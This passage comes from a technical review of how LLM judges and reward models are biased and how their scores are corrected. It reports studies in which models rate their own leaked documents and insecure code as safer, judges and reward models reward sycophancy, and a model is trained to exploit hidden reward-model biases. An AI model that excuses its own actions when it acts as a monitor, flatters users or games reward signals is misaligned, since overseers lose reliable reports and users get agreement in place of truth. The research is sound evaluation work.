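The results differed most by whether judges recognised their own outputs. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own outputs and 0.72 when they didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes leniency, because a judge may be more likely to say it wrote an answer that looks good to it.

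### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

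The self-preference of model $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of pairs in which it chooses its own answer both times. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ comes from pairs of equally good answers by two other models. One of the two is designated the target, and the baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the target both times.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Seven models could not reliably identify the better answer even when the gap was at least 2.5 points, which makes their preferences hard to interpret. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 percentage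 points, four favoured others' by more than 8, and three fell in between.

As Yang and colleagues define the baseline, subtracting it can't remove a judge's general preference for a style or length, though they argue that it does. The baseline includes each pair twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge makes the same choice in both orders, exactly one of those two entries counts, whichever style the judge prefers. The baseline is therefore half the judge's consistency rate. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order, but a judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will still appear to favour itself.

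The missing control is how often other judges choose a model's answers in the same pairs that the model judged. If they also pick LongCat's answers 74% of the time, LongCat has no special preference for its own answers. The answers in each pair are also only roughly equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points when they rated the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair.

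### Removing the text and adding a label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

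Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, leaving out two judges whose ratings nearly all fell on two adjacent scores. The estimated average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

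Despite this average, some judges probably favoured themselves while others did the opposite. When Chae and colleagues allowed self-preference to vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points. The experiment also can't show how judges treat their own writing, because it contained none.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Since the same selection received both labels, quality can't explain the gap.

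Naming the author doesn't always have this effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing who wrote each answer narrowed this gap by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not have solved the problem. The comparison holds the answer fixed but lacks an answer key, so a judge may differ from the others because it has different medical standards.

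### Judging one's own earlier actions

The structure of a conversation can also imply authorship. AI agents often review their own work, for example by writing a code change and then deciding whether it is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate an action more leniently when it appears as something they did earlier in the conversation than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation.

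In one experiment, GPT-5 fixed real software bugs and then rated its fixes, while tests showed which ones worked. When it rated them in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing fixes with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 gave the rating in the turn after the fix, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the fix. Most of the change came from higher ratings for failing fixes.

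When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, presented as its own, its AUC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone can't explain the effect. Across models, the effect was largest when a model rated its own work. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions could therefore miss the problem.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, whereas noise would produce similar numbers of both. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve their own insecure code.

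Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, usually changing the average by less than half a point out of 10. This conflicts less with Chae and colleagues' results than it seems to, since their labels moved scores by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Khullar and colleagues had correct verdicts only for the bug-fixing experiment. In the other settings, they can show that ratings depend on the format, but not how far each rating is from the truth. Their tasks were also short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

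### What reduces self-preference

Moving the action into a new conversation avoids self-attribution bias and doesn't need a new model. It may require more compute, because the monitor can't reuse computation from the agent's conversation.

Step-by-step reasoning has had inconsistent effects. Measured against the evaluator quality baseline, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU was 23.3 points without reasoning before the verdict and 9.7 with it, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH-500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. These changes are approximate because the tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of examples. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from greater reasoning effort on IFEval, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit either.

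Breaking the decision into parts worked better in one experiment. Yang and colleagues took four judges with strong self-preference and had each choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria became the judge's verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was much smaller.

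Combining judges from different companies also helps. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, a majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. Other judges contribute to the remaining bias, because GPT-5 has only one of the five votes and can't pass a failed test unless at least two others make the same error.

In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg and others used activation steering, which changes a judge's internal activations, to suppress self-preference. The method needs examples of self-preference. In their 2026 paper, Roytburg and colleagues warn that uncorrected examples are largely guesses, so an intervention built on them may target the judge's uncertainty instead of its self-preference. They recommend selecting examples with the baseline first.

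## How is sycophancy in an evaluator measured?

To measure sycophancy in an evaluator, researchers keep a response fixed, change the user's stated opinion in the prompt, and compare the scores. If the response consistently scores higher when it matches the user's opinion, the evaluator rewards agreement. The test has to include both right and wrong responses, because a response that agrees with a user who is right deserves its high score.

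### Sycophancy in assistants and in evaluators

Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An assistant that agrees is sycophantic, and a reward model that scores the agreement above a correction rewards sycophancy. An LLM judge can also change its verdict to match an opinion in its own prompt, such as a note that an expert has already rejected the answer.

A policy in training can exploit the reward model's preference by agreeing with users, but to exploit the judge's deference it must present the judge with an opinion, for instance by writing in its response that experts have approved it.

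Most research on sycophancy concerns assistants, as *Jagged Judges* (2026) points out, and a model may behave differently as a judge. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it arrives as a follow-up in conversation than when they compare both arguments side by side. An opinion shown to both the assistant and the judge can change the answer or the rating. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) therefore measures the effect of other AI agents' opinions on an answer separately from their effect on the judge's rating of it.

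### A two-by-two test

In this invented example, a question has one correct and one incorrect response. The user believes the correct answer in one version of the prompt and the incorrect answer in the other. An LLM judge scores each combination of response and prompt version five times on a ten-point scale, and the table shows the averages.

| Response | User agrees with it | User disagrees with it | Difference |
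|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.6 | 7.4 | +1.2 |
| Incorrect | 4.8 | 3.2 | +1.6 |

The sycophancy effect is the average of the two differences, 1.4 points. The correctness effect is the correct response's average score minus the incorrect response's, 8.0 − 4.0 = 4.0 points.

Testing only users who are right, or only users who are wrong, would give a misleading measure of sycophancy. When the user is right, the agreeing response leads by 8.6 − 3.2 = 5.4 points, mostly because it is correct. When the user is wrong, the agreeing response trails by 7.4 − 4.8 = 2.6 points, and the judge seems not to be sycophantic. The correct response's lead is the correctness effect plus the sycophancy effect when the user is right (4.0 + 1.4), and the correctness effect minus the sycophancy effect when the user is wrong (4.0 − 1.4). A wrong answer that agrees with the user therefore wins only if the sycophancy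 effect is larger than the correctness effect. But if every response in a group is equally right or equally wrong, nothing offsets the 1.4 points, and training favours agreement.

The sycophancy effect is an average treatment effect, like those in the rewriting experiments, but here the researcher edits the prompt and leaves the response unchanged, so no rewriter can accidentally improve the text. The edit can still change what counts as a good response. For example, a bare correct answer may deserve a lower score if the user has just stated a misconception and the answer doesn't address it. A third version of the prompt, in which the user states no opinion, helps show whether the judge rewards agreement or penalises disagreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses all three versions to test how models answer questions.

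### How large the effect must be

If repeated scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.7, an average of five has a standard error of 0.31. The sycophancy effect has the same standard error, because it is calculated by adding two of these averages, subtracting the other two and halving the result. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points, so noise is unlikely to explain an effect of 1.4. With only one score per cell, the margin would be about 1.4 points and the result would be borderline.

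As with length bias, repeating this question shows only whether the judge is sycophantic on it, and a claim about the judge in general needs many questions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature, enough to estimate each average precisely. But they had only 20 texts, so they calculated their margins of error from the variation between texts.

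Repeated scoring is uninformative for a reward model, so the effect of adding an opinion to the prompt should be compared with the effect of a placebo edit, such as a neutral remark of the same length. The wording of the opinion also matters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the same answers with and without a line of pushback on eleven leading models. The models' ranking when the pushback stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when it only challenged the answer. Effects were several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided.

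### The first evidence from preference data

In 2023, Anthropic researchers looked for the source of sycophancy in people's choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the company's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression

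$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which response has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

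Sharma and colleagues next tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Across 266 misconceptions, it scored a response that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates sycophancy, because the corrections gave no explanation, while each endorsement was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. When the corrections explained the user's mistake, the model usually scored them higher, but it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

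Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning made the policy repeat users' mistakes more often and made its feedback on a text depend more on whether the user liked the text. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the preference model can't be the only cause.

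### Whether people really prefer agreement

The regression had no label for whether the user was right, although GPT-4's judgment of truthfulness partly stood in for one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, added that label. A language model rated whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

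| Preference data | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, much of the preference for agreement concerns users who are right. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. Chatbot Arena's voters, who were usually judging answers to their own questions, favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, which collected choices from five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference for agreement.

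### Current reward models and judges

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on questions that each of them got right when the user suggested no answer. The user then suggested either a wrong answer or the right one.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
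| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The last two models have similar figures in the second column, but the 58% for AllenAI's model is much better evidence of sycophancy, because that model almost never abandoned a right answer that the user endorsed. DeBERTa, an older model, abandoned 40% of its right answers when the user endorsed them, which a preference for agreement can't explain. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses that any edit to the prompt would have changed. Removing a single direction from the models' activations had reduced length bias, but it didn't work for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

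In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had a language model write 64 responses endorsing a user's false belief and 64 correcting it, for each of many prompts. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Because corrections scored higher on the rest, an average over all prompts would hide the large minority on which training rewards the error.

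LLM judges seem to favor sycophantic answers more than reward models do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' double-rewrite experiment, three LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 questions, sampling error is too small to explain that difference. The four reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, though not always on the same questions.

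Judges also shift their scores toward opinions in their prompts. Kapetanovic and colleagues told eight judges that an answer was a revision and that an earlier version had received a specific score below 4 out of 5. They chose that score at random, so it carried no information. Seven judges lowered their scores, by an average of 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Claude's 95% interval was wide (0.25 to 1.14). With a pass mark of 4, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a test on one judge and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the shift. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for checking the work don't remove this kind of deference either.

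### What optimisation does to a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes a policy more sycophantic. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy endorses a user's false belief before training and $p'$ the probability afterwards. If training reaches the ideal balance between reward and a KL penalty, their result can be written as

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{endorses}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{corrects}]}$$

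where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Errors that have the same distribution for endorsements and corrections multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so they cancel. A constant bonus of $\Delta$ for agreeing does not cancel. If the two kinds of response otherwise earn the same rewards, the fraction is $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

Suppose the policy starts by endorsing the false belief 20% of the time and the bonus is only 0.1 points. The rate rises to 22% when $\beta$ is 1, 40% when it is 10, and 83% when it is 30. With no bonus, the rate stays at 20%, however noisy the scores are.

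In an experiment with best-of-n sampling, choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where a reward model had favoured endorsement and reduced it on the other prompts, as predicted.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar build-up in training. They selected 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for these values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that rewarded the value and once with one that rewarded its opposite.

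After 10 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher under the rubrics that rewarded the values. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. By then, all 20 pairs of models differed in the same direction. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they instead chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

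### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

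OpenAI published a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour responses that agree with them.

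As a hypothetical example, if the main signal deducts 0.1 points for unwarranted agreement and the new one adds 0.2, the total changes from −0.1 to +0.1. In the earlier example with a $\beta$ of 10, a policy that started at 20% would then end at 40% instead of 8%.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a preference for agreeable answers could raise both the training reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

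OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

The episode fits the account of a small, consistent bias growing under optimisation, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the size of any bonus for agreement, or the results of training without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Memory is one alternative cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no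 further training.

### Looking for reward-model biases in a trained model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could infer from a model's behaviour which biases it had learned to exploit. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases but held a few back. The model also exploited the held-back biases, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

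Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three discovered the hidden aim, using searches of the training data, unusual prompts and analysis of the model's internal activations. The team that failed could only prompt the model and read its replies, which was also the only access most outsiders had to GPT-4o. One team is too few to show that limited access caused the failure. The planted biases were also odder than a preference for agreement, so chocolate in an unlikely recipe could give an investigator a clue that ordinary flattery wouldn't.

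## Can human labels or more judges correct a biased evaluation?

Human labels can correct a biased average score if people label outputs from the model under evaluation. Labels on other models' outputs also work if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on every model. Adding more judges helps less, because averaging their scores removes only the errors they don't share. Correcting an average doesn't reveal which individual verdicts were wrong.

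### A judge that approves most wrong answers

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

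Suppose that a judge accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge gives it an average score of

$$0.60 \times 0.96 + 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.876$$

Increasing the sample from 1,000 items to 100,000 cuts the 95% margin of error from 2.0 points to 0.2, but the estimate is still 87.6%, nearly 28 points too high. The judge's bias also makes improvements look smaller. If the model improved by 10 points, to being right 70% of the time, its score would rise by only 2.1 points, to 89.7%.

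### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, a share $q_1$ of the right ones and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones, the estimated true accuracy is

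$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the judge in the example, this gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.126/0.21 = 0.60, which is correct.

The two rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ must be estimated from human-labelled answers, and dividing by 0.21 (Youden's J) magnifies any error in them. Suppose an expert labels 200 of the model's answers, 120 right and 80 wrong, and the judge scores an unlimited number. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 21 points. Counting the right answers among the 200, without using the judge, would give a margin of 6.8 points. If the judge were correct on 95% of both right and wrong answers, the correction would reduce the margin to 3.4 points. For a judge as lenient as the one in the example, the correction is worthwhile only if the same 200 labels can be reused to evaluate many models.

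The correction also fails if the judge reports no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. In such a case, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates.

### When the judge errs differently on different models

Reusing one set of labels assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 50%, but B's mistakes are more convincing and the judge rejects just 15% of them. The judge then accepts 90.5% of B's answers. Correcting this with the error rates measured on A gives B an estimated accuracy of (0.905 − 0.75)/0.21, or about 74%. B then appears 14 points better than A, when it is actually 10 points worse. The raw scores also put B ahead, but by only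 3 points, so the correction made the comparison less accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro exam questions. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. With shared labels, one comparison confidently ranked the better model below the worse one. Both judges were worse at grading Gemma's answers, so the explanation can't just be that the Gemma judge favoured a related model. On mathematics, the differences in J were smaller and could have been due to chance.

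Comparisons between an older and a newer model may be especially risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them. This requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving that made the method attractive.

Jain and colleagues also assume constant error rates, which they call a strong assumption. Their regression estimated each judge's two error rates and each model's share of valid feedback together, using the human labels as anchors. With labels for five models, its estimate for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 points. But the six models' true shares were mostly close together, ranging from 86.5% to 95.4%, so guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by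 only 2.3 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume anything about how the judge errs, but it needs labels for each model. The judge scores all the answers, experts label a random sample, and the average difference between the experts and the judge on that sample becomes the correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write the estimator as

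$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the expert's, $n$ is the number of labelled answers and $N$ is the number of unlabelled ones. For the 60% model, the experts' scores average 27.6 points below the judge's, and 87.6 − 27.6 = 60.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

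More verdicts from the judge shrink the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more human labels. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies between answers, not on its average size. If a judge scored every answer exactly one point too high, a single human label would be enough to correct it.

The judge in the example is wrong on some answers and right on others, so its errors vary a lot. The difference between its scores and the experts' has a variance of 0.248, compared with 0.240 for the experts' scores alone. Using this judge would make the estimate slightly less precise than using only the experts' scores. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. With the best weight, 200 labels would give the same precision as about 222 without a judge.

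The correction isn't safe to apply to another model, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If a second model is right 90% of the time, the judge scores it at 93.9%, and subtracting the first model's 27.6-point correction leaves 66.3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 90%. Lee and colleagues prefer this formula because it remains valid when the labelled answers contain a different mix of right and wrong ones.

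According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ and a closely related estimator were more precise than Rogan–Gladen on right-or-wrong scores. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also performed better when the judge was poor or treated the two models differently. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator, based on constrained maximum likelihood. PPI++ is the safer choice when human labels are available for each model. Rogan–Gladen can still be used without labels for each model, but its assumption about the judge then goes untested.

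### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any such correction can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, a judge can make each label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many answers it scores. The result covers every unbiased estimator for right-or-wrong scores on randomly chosen items, unless the estimator also models how the scores depend on the prompt.

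If a judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Such a judge can at best halve the number of answers that experts have to label.

The same judge saves fewer human labels when it evaluates a better model. Suppose a judge is correct on 95% of both right and wrong answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, each human label combined with the judge's scores gives as much precision as 5.1 human labels alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, that figure falls to 1.8, because the model's errors are so rare that the judge's own mistakes obscure them.

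In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the gain, but it remained below a factor of two for the strongest models.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises to a factor of four.

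### Why agreement does not bound bias

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can still be biased enough to overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. That level of agreement therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so ranking them on agreement alone would require agreement above 99% on every model.

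High agreement is also easy to achieve when few answers are wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. The judge in the example would agree with the experts on about 91% of data with that error rate while missing three-quarters of the errors. A judge that accepted all feedback as valid would agree 92.5% of the time.

### What several judges add

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of different judges overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. Any two judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of votes is

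$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. This is the same arithmetic as for an ensemble of reward models. Adding any number of similar judges would bring the total to only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

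Ambiguous items explain only part of this. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it had 2.0.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. *CARE* (2026) instead models the hidden factors that can mislead several judges at once. Kohli argues that this method faces the same limit but didn't test it.

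The effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate a panel is. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product data for online shops, found only about 2.6 effective votes among 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. On two of Kohli's other datasets, however, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires labels, so someone without them may still prefer a panel to risking a poor judge.

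Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. This fits a finding the paper cites from *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

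The errors of leading judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, so the added independence didn't fully make up for the small judges' lower accuracy.

Shared errors can also make a chance difference look significant. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, such a test found a significant difference where a test that counted each pair once did not.

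### Changing the number of votes needed

When most judges are too lenient, requiring fewer votes for a rejection can help. In Jain and colleagues' study, after the researchers had recovered many missing verdicts, a simple majority vote misjudged a model's share of valid feedback by up to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

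Even this rule caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, and 26% was accepted by all 14 judges. The scores were close to the truth because the rule also rejected some valid feedback, which nearly offset the invalid feedback it accepted. This balance depends on the models being right about 90% of the time. With the same error rates, the rule would give a model that was right 60% of the time a score of about 85%.

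### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require human labels. They make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting a response, and measure how far the judge's scores move. They then add random noise to the scores, which is meant to mask the effect of the bias. If $D$ is a set of responses, $D'$ is the same set with one response changed, and $M$ gives the final scores, the guarantee is

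$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert_2>\tau\big]\le\delta$$

With $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.01, such a change has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than half a point in total, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

But this guarantee depends on the judge's scores already moving very little, by less than $\tau\sqrt{\delta/2}$ (about 0.035 here), rather than on the noise. The theorem sets a maximum amount of noise but no minimum, so almost none would also do. To help meet the limit on score movement, Feuer and colleagues shrink all the scores towards a central value. If reformatting normally moves a judge's scores by 0.35, shrinking their spread to a tenth is enough. But this also shrinks the score differences that reflect real quality to a tenth, so the bias is just as large by comparison and the ranking stays the same.

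On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, the final scores correlated with the judges' original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. A high correlation shows that the method preserved the original ranking, including any bias in it. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy, and their guarantee covers only the biases they measured and unknown biases whose effect is no larger than that of the measured ones.

### Comparing mitigation strategies

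Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias, most of which change the prompt or combine several verdicts. In the "combined" strategy in the table, the judge reasons step by step, applies a rubric, and compares the answers in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is recorded as a tie. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

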